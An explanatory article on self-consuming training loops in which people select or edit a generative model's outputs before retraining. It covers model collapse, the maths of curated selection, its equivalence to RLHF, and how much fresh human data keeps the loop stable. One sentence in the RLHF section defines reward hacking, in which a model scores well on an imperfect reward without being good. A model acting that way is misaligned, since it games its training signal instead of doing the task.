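# Self-consuming training loops when humans curate or edit a model's own outputs

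## How models come to be trained on outputs that people have chosen

In a self-consuming training loop, each new version of a generative model learns partly or wholly from the outputs of earlier versions. Generative models produce text, images, sound or video, usually in answer to a written request. Their outputs have spread across the web, where developers gather much of their training data. Developers also generate training data deliberately when human-made data are scarce or expensive. People often select or edit outputs before later models train on them. For example, a user may keep one picture out of four, or an annotator may accept a draft or correct it.

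Curation is any human step that decides which outputs enter the next training set, whether by choosing, accepting or rejecting them. Editing changes the output itself. Early work on self-consuming loops left both out. It found that models trained repeatedly on their own raw output deteriorate, which researchers call model collapse. The term covers losses of both quality and variety. A model can lose variety without losing quality, for example if it still produces flawless pictures but they all look alike. When people choose the outputs, it also matters how their preferences change what the model produces.

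Mathematically, a generative model is a probability distribution p that gives each possible output x a probability p(x), and generating means drawing at random from p. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) describes training as looking, among the distributions the model can express, for one close to the unknown distribution that the dataset came from. The usual criterion is maximum likelihood, which picks the distribution under which the dataset would have been most probable. Retraining means fitting the next distribution to a new dataset.

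### One round of the loop

Round t begins when the current model, pₜ, generates a batch of outputs. A curator reviews them, often a few at a time, and chooses which to keep. The developer mixes the chosen outputs with reference data, which come from a source other than the current model. Reference data are usually human-made, though some authors use samples from the first model. The developer then fits pₜ₊₁, the model for the next round, to this mixture.

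The fraction of reference data in the mixture is the reference share, α. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, write the whole round as one maximisation. In terms of α, the next model pₜ₊₁ is the distribution p that maximises

α · E_ref[log p(x)] + (1 − α) · E_cur[log p(x)]

Here E_ref is the average over reference data and E_cur is the average over the curated outputs of pₜ. If the model can express any distribution and the data are unlimited, the solution is a mixture of the reference distribution, with weight α, and the distribution of curated outputs, with weight 1 − α. The model learns only from its own curated outputs when α = 0, and there is no loop when α = 1 because it learns only from reference data.

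Papers use different symbols for this. Ferbach and colleagues use λ for the ratio of synthetic to reference data, so α = 1/(1+λ), and λ = 3 means that a quarter of the mixture is reference data. Other papers use η for the synthetic share, which gives α = 1 − η. Xie and Hu use λ for the synthetic share, so a mixture with a quarter reference data has λ = 0.75 in their equation.

### Where such loops exist

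The image generator Midjourney is a clear example of the curation step. A user types a description into a chat channel, the program returns four images, and the user can ask for an enlarged version of a favourite (*Iteratively Prompting Multimodal LLMs to Reproduce Natural and AI-Generated Images*, 2024). Much of this happens in public, which allowed Sun, Pan and colleagues (2023) to download the channel's history for *JourneyDB* and collect 4,692,751 images with their prompts.

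Ferbach and colleagues use JourneyDB as their main example and say that it contains only images that users enlarged. Sun and colleagues, who built the dataset, mention the users' choice and the download but no such filter, so it may also include some images that users did not enlarge. They built it to test how well models understand generated images, not to train Midjourney's successor. JourneyDB is best seen as a large collection of outputs that people picked, on which anyone could train a model.

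LAION-Aesthetics comes closer to a closed loop. The non-profit LAION had compiled LAION-5B, a collection of 5.86 billion captioned images from the web. To sort it, LAION trained a small model to predict the ratings that volunteers had given AI-generated images on a scale from 1 to 10 (Schuhmann, 2022). The first version learned from 5,000 of these ratings. A later version added more of them, along with ratings of logos and of about 250,000 photographs from a competition website. LAION then used the model to score the LAION-5B images that had English captions, and published those that scored above various thresholds. About 600 million scored 5 or higher, and the first version of the image generator Stable Diffusion was trained on that subset.

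Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, found that LAION-5B contains images from earlier generators, including StyleGAN and DALL-E. Some AI-generated images therefore passed through a filter based on human taste before being used to train a new generator. They were probably a small part of LAION-5B, which dates from early 2022 or before. Human judgement also entered in a second way, because the filter had itself learned people's taste from AI-generated images.

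*The Algorithmic Gaze* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026), an audit of the predictor, found that only 294 people had rated the AI-generated images and that the 50 most active gave 87.4% of the ratings. The median image had a single rating. Schuhmann, LAION's founder, weighted the sources by looking at the results and following his own taste. The predictor gave 6.5 or more to 208 of 214 paintings by Édouard Cortès, who painted realistic street scenes, but to only one of 762 by Picasso and none of 479 by Dalí. Each competition photograph had many votes, and voters disagreed most about the unconventional ones, but the training used only the average score. A theory that uses one number for how much "the curator" likes an image therefore describes this filter fairly accurately, although it is a crude picture of human taste.

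Image developers have become guarded about their data, so it is hard to tell how much they still rely on such filters. Taylor and colleagues quote the description of a 2024 Stable Diffusion model, which mentions only "synthetic data and filtered publicly available data".

Text reaches training sets by similar routes. According to the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), the language model's developers sampled several answers to each request from their strongest in-house models, had a separate model compare the answers in pairs using a checklist of accuracy, usefulness and style, and fine-tuned on the ranked results. People do this work when it consists of checking drafts. In *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025), a study of how language models reason, annotators reviewed and corrected a program's labels for the reasoning steps instead of starting from scratch. The labels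 were used for analysis, not retraining, but the method applies more generally. A developer who trains on text produced this way is training on the model's own words wherever the annotator left them unchanged. *Self-Correcting Self-Consuming Loops for Generative Model Training* (2024) studies loops in which a person or a program makes such corrections before each retraining.

These cases show that the individual steps are ordinary practice, but none documents the loop the theory describes, which runs for many rounds with the same curators.

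### Loss by chance

The baseline for comparison is a training loop with no curator. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) attribute the model's decline in such a loop to errors that build up from round to round. The model may be unable to express the true distribution, or the training procedure may miss the best fit. But in their account, the primary error comes from the finite size of every dataset, which causes decline even when the model and the training are perfect.

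Suppose a model reproduces the frequencies in its training set exactly, and each round uses M outputs. An output with probability 1/M appears once per round on average, but the chance that it doesn't appear at all in a given round is (1 − 1/M)^M, or about 37% for large M. If it doesn't appear, the next model gives it probability zero, and it can't return in any later round. More common outputs eventually disappear in the same way, until only one remains. Shumailov and colleagues showed that the loop must end in this state, and that each output's chance of being the one that remains equals its original probability.

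Model collapse may take many rounds of training. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, calculated that a word that occurs c times in the original data is still present after k rounds with probability at least 1 − e^(−c/k). A word that occurred 100 times thus has at least a 63% chance of lasting 100 rounds.

Shumailov and colleagues also ran the loop on a language model, Meta's small OPT-125m. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia articles, had it write a continuation for every passage, and fine-tuned the next generation on those continuations. When they kept none of the original text for training, later generations did worse on held-out original text. When they put back a random tenth of the original data each time, performance fell only slightly. Later generations produced more of the sequences to which the first model gave high probability,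 along with some strange ones that it would never have produced. However, the experiment does not isolate sampling error, because the researchers generated text by beam search. Beam search looks for highly probable continuations instead of drawing at random, so it already favours common outputs over rare ones.

The arithmetic of chance is clearest for a Gaussian, the bell curve, which has only a mean and a variance σ². Draw n samples from it, fit a new Gaussian to them, and repeat. Maximum likelihood estimates the variance as the average squared distance of the samples from their own mean. But that mean has moved with the samples. Its expected squared distance from the true mean is σ²/n, and the estimate falls short by exactly this amount on average:

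E[σ²ₜ₊₁] = σ²ₜ − σ²ₜ/n = ((n − 1)/n) · σ²ₜ

With n = 100, the expected variance shrinks by 1% each round, falling to 90% of its original value after ten rounds and 37% after a hundred.

The variance goes to zero even if the estimator divides by n − 1 instead of n, which removes the shortfall and keeps the expected variance constant. Suresh and colleagues explain that each round then multiplies the variance by a random factor whose average is 1, and a long product of such factors nearly always shrinks. For instance, 1.5 and 0.5 average 1, but their product is 0.75. A few rare runs with enormous variance keep the average constant, while the variance in a typical run shrinks over a time that grows roughly in proportion to n. Alemohammad and colleagues prove the same collapse for Gaussians in any number of dimensions and point out that the mean also takes a random walk, so quality declines along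 with variety.

A biased estimator makes the degradation worse. Mayer, Luzi and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Fairness and Mitigating MADness in Generative Models*, illustrate this with a uniform distribution between 0 and an unknown upper limit. Maximum likelihood estimates the limit as the largest sample, which can never exceed the true limit, so the range shrinks towards zero as the model is repeatedly refitted to its own samples. They also retrained BigGAN, an image generator, on its own pictures. It collapsed after three generations, while a version with a penalty against this kind of bias stayed stable over the same period.

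*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues that collapse comes from fresh randomness at every round. Larger samples therefore slow it down. *Context Collapse* (2026) shows that the refitted Gaussian keeps its variance if and only if the dataset grows faster than linearly from round to round. Keeping older data also helps. In *Collapse or Thrive?*, Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) saw collapse when new outputs replaced earlier data, but not when they were added to it.

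### Loss by selection

Larger samples don't prevent selection from reducing variance. Alemohammad and colleagues found this when they modelled "cherry-picking", the habit of keeping only the best-looking outputs, as sampling closer to the centre of the distribution. For a Gaussian, they drew from a bell curve whose variance was λ times that of the fitted model, with λ between 0 and 1. (This λ measures sampling bias and is unrelated to the reference share.) With unlimited samples there is no estimation error, but the variance is still multiplied by λ every round. At λ = 0.8, only 11% of it is left after ten rounds, compared with 90% when chance alone reduces it with n = 100.

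In their experiments, they retrained a diffusion model, a common type of image generator, on its own handwritten digits. Without biased sampling, the digits were illegible by the tenth generation. With it, they stayed realistic but became less varied, approaching a single version of each numeral. Biased sampling also improved the quality of images from StyleGAN2, trained on faces, but made them lose diversity faster.

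Sampling near the centre is only a rough stand-in for a human curator, because people do not necessarily prefer what a model produces most often. A theory of curation has to allow them a taste of their own. The usual device is a reward, a number r(x) that stands for how much the curator likes output x, whether or not the curator is aware of it. The exponential of the reward, e^r, is the choice weight. Under the Bradley–Terry rule, which Luce extended from pairs to larger sets, a curator who sees K outputs picks each with a probability equal to its choice weight divided by the sum of all the weights on offer:

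P(pick xₖ) = e^r(xₖ) / (e^r(x₁) + … + e^r(x_K))

If four images have choice weights 4, 2, 1 and 1, the user picks each with probability equal to its weight divided by the total of 8, which gives 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Only the ratios between weights matter, so doubling every weight, which is equivalent to adding the same constant to every reward, leaves the probabilities unchanged. The rule allows for inconsistent choices, since the favourite is passed over half the time in this example, but it is known to handle near-duplicates poorly. If two images have equal weight, each is chosen half the time. Adding a near-copy of one lowers the other's chance to a third, although a real user's preference between the two designs has not changed.

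The pool size, K, is the number of outputs the curator chooses from. Suppose a model draws cats and dogs equally often, and a cat has choice weight 2 and a dog 1. With K = 2, a quarter of the pools hold two cats, a quarter hold two dogs, and half hold one of each, from which the curator picks the cat two times in three. Cats therefore make up 1/4 + 1/2 · 2/3 = 7/12 of the selected images, or 58%. If each new model fits the selected images exactly and trains on nothing else, the share rises to 66%, 74%, 80% and 86% in the following rounds. This rise comes from the curator's repeated slight preference for cats, not from chance. Larger pools strengthen the effect. The first round takes cats to 63% with K = 4 and to 67% as K grows without limit, while K = 1 means no curation at all.

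Reference data counteract this shift. If half of every training set comes from the original even mixture (α = 1/2), the share of cats settles at about 58%. The resulting output distribution is a fixed point, meaning that another round of curation and training leaves it unchanged.

Without reference data, dogs disappear from the model's outputs, and the reward variance (the variance of the choice weight among those outputs) falls to zero. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the reward variance vanishes in general as curation drives the reward towards its maximum. Outputs can still differ when the reward variance is zero. If the curator is indifferent between black cats and white ones, selection itself does not change their proportions, and any further loss of variety among them happens by chance.

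Two common measures of how far a loop has moved from its starting distribution are total variation distance and Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set of outputs. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no outputs in common. *Towards Theoretical Understandings of Self-Consuming Generative Models* (2024) uses it to track drift from the original data. KL divergence, written KL(p‖q), is the average of log(p(x)/q(x)) over outputs x drawn from p. It is zero when p and q are identical, infinite if q assigns zero probability to something p produces, and generally different when p and q are swapped.

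## One rater with a fixed taste

The simplest curated loop has one curator with a fixed reward r(x) and no reference data (α = 0). Ferbach and colleagues proved the main theorems about this case. The curator can represent a whole population if a single reward describes everyone's choices.

The curator picks one output from each pool of K independent outputs by the Bradley–Terry rule. The analysis assumes unlimited data and a perfect fit, so predicting the next model only requires working out how often the curator picks each output.

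### The update

An output x can occupy any of the K places in a pool, and it lands in a given place with probability pₜ(x). Write w(x) for its choice weight, e^r(x), and S for the total weight of its K − 1 rivals. The curator picks x over those rivals with probability w(x)/(w(x) + S). All K places are alike, so the next model's probability for x is K times the result for one place:

pₜ₊₁(x) = pₜ(x) · H(x), where H(x) = K · E[w(x) / (w(x) + S)]

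The average E is taken over rivals drawn from pₜ, and H(x) measures the advantage of x over these rivals. If all weights are equal, the curator picks x from its pool one time in K, H(x) is 1, and the distribution stays the same. The share of x grows when H(x) is above 1 and shrinks when it is below 1. A higher weight always gives a higher H.

The fraction inside the average is less than 1, so H(x) is always less than K. With pairs, no output can double its share in a round, and with Midjourney's four images, none can quadruple it. However much the curator likes it, an output that starts at one in a million therefore needs at least 19 rounds of pairwise choice to become the majority, or ten rounds of choice among four. Ferbach and colleagues describe small pools as a form of regularisation, meaning that they limit how far one round can move the model.

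As pools grow, the rivals' average weight approaches the model's mean choice weight, Eₜ[w], by the law of large numbers, and the contribution of x to the pool's total becomes negligible. This gives Lemma 2.1 of their paper:

pₜ₊₁(x) = pₜ(x) · w(x) / Eₜ[w]

Each round multiplies every output's probability by its choice weight, then rescales the results to sum to 1. Population geneticists use the same equation for competing types with constant fitness. Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025), in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, note that nobody can review infinitely many candidates and treat the formula as the limiting case of ideal curation. Even in this limit, the curator does not always choose the best output, because under the Bradley–Terry rule an output with twice the weight of another is chosen only twice as often, whatever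 the size of the pool.

Suppose a model has three possible outputs, A, B and C, with choice weights 1, 2 and 4. The first model produces A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%, so its most common output is the one the curator likes least. The mean choice weight is 0.6 · 1 + 0.3 · 2 + 0.1 · 4 = 1.6. A large-pool round multiplies the shares of A, B and C by 1/1.6, 2/1.6 and 4/1.6.

When K = 2, C's chance of winning depends on its rival. C meets A 60% of the time and wins four times in five, meets B 30% of the time and wins two times in three, and meets another C 10% of the time, when each wins half the time. C's overall chance of winning is therefore 0.48 + 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.73. Multiplying by K gives H = 1.46, which raises C's share from 10% to 14.6%.

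| | A (weight 1) | B (weight 2) | C (weight 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| One round, K = 2 | 50.4% | 35.0% | 14.6% |
| One round, K = 4 | 44.2% | 37.1% | 18.7% |
| One round, very large K | 37.5% | 37.5% | 25.0% |
| Five rounds, K = 2 | 13.1% | 39.6% | 47.3% |
| Five rounds, very large K | 0.5% | 8.5% | 90.9% |

B's share rises at first and then falls. B's weight of 2 is above the initial mean of 1.6, but one round with a large pool raises the mean to 2.125, and B's share shrinks from then on. With K = 2, the same reversal comes after the fourth round. An output that the curator likes moderately well can therefore become more common for several rounds and still disappear.

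With pairwise choice, C takes eleven rounds to reach 91%, compared with five when the pools are very large. Pool size changes how fast the loop moves but not where it ends up. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from a judge that sometimes accepts wrong answers and rejects right ones. As long as the judge accepts right answers more often than wrong ones, its errors mainly affect how long learning takes.

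### The same result as reinforcement learning from human feedback

Developers who want a model to suit human taste often use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They ask people to compare outputs, fit a reward function to the answers, and adjust the model to raise its average reward. A penalty holds the new model p close to the original p₀. It guards against reward hacking, in which a model finds outputs that score well on an imperfect reward function without being good. The objective is to maximise

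E_p[r(x)] − β · KL(p‖p₀)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. To solve it, let q(x) be p₀(x) · e^(r(x)/β) divided by a constant Z that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The objective then equals β · log Z − β · KL(p‖q). The first term does not depend on p, and the KL divergence is smallest, at zero, when p = q. The best model is therefore q, the original distribution multiplied by e^(r/β) and rescaled.

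Each large-pool round of the loop multiplies the model by e^r, so t rounds multiply p₀ by e^(tr). The result is exactly the model that RLHF would give with a penalty of strength β = 1/t. The five large-pool rounds in the example correspond to β = 0.2.

Ferbach and colleagues call the connection surprising, because the developer never uses a reward or a penalty and only fits a model to data by maximum likelihood. The developer does not need to know what the curator rejected. Bertrand, Ferbach and colleagues note in *Some Challenges around Retraining Generative Models on Their Own Data* that a collection like JourneyDB holds only the winners of each choice, whereas RLHF works from comparisons. Anyone who trains on pictures that users picked is therefore optimising for those users' taste, perhaps without intending to.

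In practice, though, an RLHF developer chooses β and keeps it fixed, while the equivalent penalty in the loop falls from 1 to 1/2 to 1/3 and continues towards zero as retraining continues. Many rounds of curation therefore correspond to RLHF with a much weaker penalty. Ferbach and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Kirk and colleagues in which a single course of RLHF already made a language model's outputs less diverse.

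The match is exact only for very large pools. After one pairwise round in the example, the ratio of C to A has grown by a factor of 1.74 and the ratio of B to A by 1.39. Under RLHF with any β, C's factor would be the square of B's, because C's reward exceeds A's by twice as much as B's does. If B's factor were 1.39, C's would be 1.93. Small pools reduce the advantage of the most popular outputs, so no single β reproduces their effect.

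### Why the reward rises and its variance disappears

Lemma 2.2 describes the average. Let w\* be the highest choice weight among the outputs that the first model can produce. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the mean choice weight grows in every round by at least an amount proportional to the reward variance, Varₜ[w]:

Eₜ₊₁[w] ≥ Eₜ[w] + ((K − 1)/K) · Varₜ[w] / w\*

The reason is visible in a single pool with weights w₁ to w_K. Someone who picked blindly would get the plain average of these weights. The curator picks each output in proportion to its weight, so the expected weight of the pick is the sum of the squared weights divided by the sum of the weights. Subtracting the plain average leaves

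(sum over all pairs of (wᵢ − wⱼ)²) / (K · (w₁ + … + w_K))

This is never negative, and it is positive whenever two outputs in the pool differ in weight. Averaging over pools then gives the lemma, because the squared difference between two independent draws averages twice the variance, a pool contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, and the total weight in the denominator is at most K · w\*.

In the three-output example, the reward variance starts at 0.84. With K = 2, the lemma guarantees a gain of at least 0.105 in the mean choice weight, and the actual gain is 0.188. With very large pools, the guarantee is 0.21 and the actual gain is 0.525. The bound is loose because it allows for pools full of the best outputs, which are rare at the start.

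The mean cannot exceed w\*, so the total gain over all rounds is finite. Each round's gain is at least a fixed multiple of that round's reward variance, so the sum of the variances is also finite, and the variance must approach zero.

Ferbach and colleagues prove that the mean also reaches w\* by showing that the share of outputs above any given reward level never falls, so some outputs with rewards near w\* always remain. As long as the mean is clearly below those rewards, the variance stays above zero and the mean keeps rising.

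The variance can rise before it shrinks. In the example, with very large pools, it rises from 0.84 to 1.47 over the first two rounds, as C becomes common enough to contrast with the rest, then falls to 0.35 by the fifth. A developer who monitored only the variance would at first see the curator's choices becoming more varied in quality.

RLHF depends on variance in a similar way. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that training can be extremely slow when the reward function gives a model's outputs similar scores, even if it ranks them perfectly. Experiments with language models of up to 8 billion parameters support this result. In both cases, a model improves by favouring some of its outputs over others, and similar scores give it little basis for doing so.

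The lemma applies only if there is a highest weight. Suppose the outputs are numbers from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and the curator prefers larger ones, with r(x) = x. One large-pool round produces the same curve centred on 1, the next centres it on 2, and so on. The curve never narrows, because there is always a larger number to prefer. Ferbach and colleagues consider a maximum reasonable for images, since pixel values are bounded and a reward that varies continuously over them must be bounded too.

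### What is left at the end

Theorem 2.1 identifies the outputs that remain, which cannot be inferred from a high average reward alone. Suppose the first model gives positive probability to the set of outputs with the highest reward. Let p\* be the first model restricted to that set and rescaled so that its probabilities add up to 1. Ferbach and colleagues prove that KL(p\*‖pₜ) goes to zero, so the loop converges to p\*.

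Their proof rests on the fact that H depends on x only through its reward. Two outputs with equal reward have the same H in every round, so their proportions relative to each other never change. It follows that KL(p\*‖pₜ) equals −log of the share of top-reward outputs in pₜ, and the remaining step is to show that this share rises to 1. In the example the divergence falls from 2.30 to 0.10 over five large-pool rounds. (The reversed divergence, KL(pₜ‖p\*), would be infinite throughout, since p\* gives no probability to A or B.)

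If the first model gives positive probability to rewards arbitrarily close to the highest one, but not to the highest reward itself, p\* does not exist. This happens when a continuous range of outputs has a single best point. The model then concentrates more and more tightly around that point, and the mean choice weight still approaches its maximum.

Variety can therefore survive, but only among outputs the curator likes equally well. Suppose C comes in black and white versions, which make up 7% and 3% of the first model's outputs. If the curator likes both equally, they end up at 70% and 30% of outputs.

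Ferbach and colleagues demonstrated this with a small diffusion model trained on points in a plane, grouped in eight Gaussian clusters. The reward was at its maximum everywhere within a distance of 1 from any of four chosen points. Over four rounds, the model moved towards the distribution the theorem predicts. The reward variance collapsed, but the points stayed spread over several separate regions.

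Exact ties are fragile, however. Zhao and colleagues prove that without reference data, the loop's limit is unstable under bounded changes to the reward. For example, if white's choice weight rises by 1%, from 4 to 4.04, while black's stays at 4, the ratio of white to black grows by 1% in every large-pool round. The ratio doubles in 70 rounds and grows about 145-fold in 500, and eventually a 70–30 mixture becomes pure white.

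People are unlikely to like two different pictures exactly equally, so under a strict reading of the theorem, very little variety survives. But small differences in preference have little effect over ten or twenty rounds, and the model keeps most of the variety among outputs that the curator likes almost equally.

The loop also cannot produce any output that the first model could not. Every later probability is p₀(x) multiplied by a series of H values, so an output with probability zero in the first model keeps probability zero. Even if the curator would give some output D a choice weight of 100, D never appears if the first model cannot produce it. The maximum that the mean approaches is therefore the maximum over the outputs the first model could already produce.

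The starting point also matters because a distribution is a fixed point exactly when all its outputs have the same reward, whether high or low. A model that produces only A will not change, and neither will one that produces only C, because the curator has nothing to choose between.

### Experiments with a simulated rater

Ferbach and colleagues tested the theory on simple two-dimensional data and on small photographs. In each test, a formula or a trained classifier supplied the reward, so no people took part.

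The simplest test again used eight Gaussian clusters. The researchers first trained a diffusion model on 5,000 real points. In each of eight rounds, they generated 10,000 points, paired them, kept one from each pair by the Bradley–Terry rule, and trained a new model from scratch on the 5,000 winners. The reward was zero within 1 unit of the centre of one chosen cluster and fell by 10 for each unit beyond that. A point one unit outside this disc had a choice weight of e^−10, about 1/22,000 of the weight of a point inside it.

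The model collapsed onto the chosen cluster, which fits the formula. If the clusters start equal and points elsewhere almost never beat points in the favoured cluster, that cluster's share should rise from 12.5% to 23%, 41%, 66%, 88% and 99% over five rounds. The flat disc also mattered, because if the reward had peaked at a single point, the theory would have predicted collapse towards that point instead of a whole cluster.

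In the "two moons" test, the data formed two interlocking crescents. A small neural network learned to tell them apart, and the reward was proportional to its estimated probability that a point belonged to one of them. After a few rounds of pairwise selection, only that crescent was left.

For photographs, Ferbach and colleagues used CIFAR-10, whose 50,000 training images are divided equally among ten classes, such as cats, ships and airplanes. They trained an image generator on it, then ran the loop with VGG11, a classifier that labels 92.39% of test images correctly, as the rater. In each round, the generator produced 50,000 images and selection kept 2,500 of them. They do not give the pool size for these runs, so nobody can check the runs' speed against the formula.

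In one run, the reward was five times the classifier's probability that the image showed an airplane. Over ten rounds, the average reward rose steadily and airplanes came to dominate the output. The preference was so strong that an image with an airplane probability of 1 had 148 times the choice weight of an image with a probability of 0, and would have won 99.3% of direct comparisons between them. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) found the same drift towards airplanes in a separate CIFAR-10 experiment with honest raters who preferred that class.

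In another run, the reward was 15 times the classifier's confidence, meaning the highest probability it assigned to any class. An image classified with complete confidence had about 4.5 times the choice weight of one classified with 90% confidence, regardless of class. Over twenty rounds, average confidence rose, as the lemma predicts, but the ten classes also drifted further and further from equal shares.

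The classifier recognises some classes more confidently than others, so selecting for confidence indirectly selects for those classes. According to Theorem 2.1, each class should end up with the share it had among the first model's highest-confidence images, and these shares need not be equal.

Ferbach and colleagues conclude that filtering the web could create or strengthen unintended biases. The experiment shows how this could happen with one classifier. Human raters do not choose pictures by classifier confidence, but a preference for clear, typical pictures might have a similar effect if some subjects are easier to depict clearly.

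Ferbach and colleagues also measured whether the images got worse. Precision, which measures how well generated images fall within the range of real ones, rose in both runs, while recall, which measures how much of that range the model covers, fell. The Fréchet inception distance, which compares the overall statistics of generated and real images, got much worse, and they attribute this mostly to the unequal classes. The runs thus showed model collapse in the sense that the images lost variety, but not in the sense that they lost quality. When the researchers mixed in real images in further runs, the classes stayed close to equal.

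### How far the assumptions hold

The theory treats every new model as a perfect copy of the curated distribution. Neural networks smooth over their data, so they can produce outputs that the previous model practically never made. Some of these will be errors, but a few could be better than anything in the training set. Curation would then make the better ones more common, and the loop could pass the theory's ceiling. These new outputs come from imperfect training, because the curator can only choose from what the model produces.

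The CIFAR-10 runs tested this assumption only partly. Training the generator from scratch took 20 hours on a powerful processor, so Ferbach and colleagues fine-tuned the existing model in each round. They point out that fine-tuning makes a loop with real data easier to keep stable, because every round starts from parameters that already work well. This may partly explain the rise in precision. They also used a million training images per round, or 400 passes over the 2,500 selected pictures when no real data are added. This much repetition can make a network memorise individual images, and the formula for H does not account for the resulting loss of variety.

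With finite samples, a model can also lose parts of its distribution by chance, as happens without a curator. Bertrand and colleagues retrained a diffusion model on its own samples of eight Gaussian clusters, with no selection, and it collapsed over the course of 100 retrainings. So a loop that ends in a single cluster is not by itself evidence of a curator's influence.

Chance does not explain the results of Ferbach and colleagues. Their model lost seven of eight clusters within eight rounds, keeping only the one they had rewarded. In the CIFAR-10 runs, chance would shift the share of a class that makes up 10% of 2,500 selected images by about 0.6 percentage points per round, or about 3 points over twenty rounds. Chance would also favour different classes in each run, but three independent runs of the confidence experiment followed nearly the same course.

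Chance matters more over longer periods, and it affects the variety that selection does not remove. With finite samples, the proportions of the black and white versions of C drift from 70% and 30% until one version is lost. Rare favourites are at risk from the first round. If the curator's favourite output has a probability of one in a million, it has a 95% chance of not appearing among the first 50,000 images. The loop would then settle on the best output that did appear.

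Zhao and colleagues' assumption of an unchanging reward still allows a curator's liking for an output to fluctuate at random from one choice to the next. The loop converges if the fluctuations follow the same pattern for every output. A lasting change in taste is more serious, because the loop removes the outputs it would need to adapt. After five large-pool rounds in the example, A is down to 0.5%. If the curator's taste then reversed, so that A had weight 4 and C weight 1, A would need five more large-pool rounds to return to its original 60%, and a longer first phase would have required a longer recovery. With finite samples, A might have disappeared altogether.

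Taste may also change in response to the model itself, a case that *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) analyses. A single reward cannot represent people who disagree. Ferbach and colleagues note that the raters behind one well-known set of scored AI images were mostly from Western, educated and wealthy societies, so the taste that a loop amplifies may belong to a narrow group. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn’t Have to Collapse* shows that curating with several different rewards can reduce the loss of variety.

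Finally, the theory assumes that the developer discards all earlier data in each round. Ferbach and colleagues expect that keeping that data would stabilise the loop and prevent the reward variance from collapsing, but they leave the proof to future work. Kazdan and colleagues found that accumulating data does reduce the effects of chance in loops without a curator.

Keeping the data from every round is a less promising defence against selection, at least if each round adds a batch of the same size. The new batch in round t then makes up only about 1/t of the training set, so the model changes ever more slowly. But the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, and the same formula for H implies that the top-reward outputs still dominate eventually. The original human data lose their influence because their share of the training set shrinks towards zero.

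## How much fresh human data keeps the loop stable

Keeping old outputs only slows the curator down. A developer can do more by adding the same share of reference data, α, to every new training set. The update then becomes

pₜ₊₁(x) = α · p_ref(x) + (1 − α) · pₜ(x) · H(x)

where p_ref is the distribution of the reference data and H(x), as before, is the advantage of x over its rivals in the pool. How large α must be depends on the goal. In a stable loop, the model settles at one distribution and returns to it after a disturbance. That distribution may still consist almost entirely of the curator's favourite, so a loop can be stable without being diverse.

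### Reference data without a curator

Without a curator, H(x) is 1 for every output. If every fit is perfect and data are unlimited, each round multiplies the gap between the model and the reference distribution by 1 − α, so any positive share of fresh human data eventually closes the gap. With α = 0.1, 35% of the gap remains after ten rounds.

Real models cannot express the data distribution exactly, and refitting an imperfect model to its own output can amplify its errors. In 2024, Bertrand, Bose and colleagues proved that the loop will still return to the best model the network can express if it starts close enough to that model and the share of real data in each training set, α, is above 2/3. Their proof did not cover smaller values of α.

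Ferbach and colleagues extended the result in their Theorem 2.2. Their condition depends on three quantities. One is the distance between the data and the best model the network can express. Another is how sharply the average log-likelihood falls as the parameters move away from that best model. The third, L, limits how much this sharpness can vary from one output to another. Multiply the distance by L, divide by the sharpness, and call the result u. If u is below 1, the loop returns to the best model whenever

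α > 2u / (1 + 2u)

The required share of reference data is the old two thirds for u close to 1, 17% for u = 0.1, and 2% for u = 0.01. A flexible network with a clearly defined best fit thus needs little reference data. Under the theorem, with u = 0.1 and α = 1/4, the parameter error shrinks by about 11% per round, compared with 25% if the network could express the data perfectly. However, the result assumes unlimited samples, and Ferbach and colleagues do not estimate u for any actual network.

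### Keeping the data from every round

Keeping all earlier data is a better defence when there is no curator. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (Dey and Donoho, 2024) compares this with a loop that discards the old data in each round. It builds on work by Gerstgrasser and colleagues, who proved for linear regression that if the data accumulate, the model's excess error on new examples is at most π²/6 (about 1.645) times that of the first model, which learned from human data alone.

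The number comes from a sum that is easy to derive for a model that only estimates an average. Suppose the first model takes the mean of n human measurements, with an error variance of V. Each later model generates n new measurements, whose mean differs from the current estimate by a random error that also has variance V. If the developer discards the old data, these errors pile up, and the variance after G rounds is G · V. If the developer keeps everything, the new batch in round G makes up only 1/G of the data and shifts the estimate by only 1/G of its error. The variance of that shift is V/G², so the total is

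V · (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/G²)

which stays below V · π²/6. After ten rounds the variance is 1.55 times its original value, compared with ten times if the old data are gone.

Dey and Donoho prove that the same bound holds for a large class of models and estimators, including logistic regression. They assume that the model family contains the true distribution, that the inputs come from a known distribution the model does not have to learn, and that each batch is large. Their framework allows some data points to have more weight than others, but a point's weight must be independent of the point itself. This excludes curation, because curators choose outputs for what they contain.

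The bound therefore covers only loss from random error. Random errors partly cancel, so their combined size depends on the sum of their squares, but a curator's shifts all point the same way and add up without limit.

Accumulation also does not repair errors. Ferbach and colleagues prove that with unlimited data and no curator, a model that keeps retraining on all earlier rounds in fixed proportions stays exactly where the first such mixture put it, so it never moves closer to the human data. Including a constant share of reference data does move it back toward the human data.

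### A single outside data point

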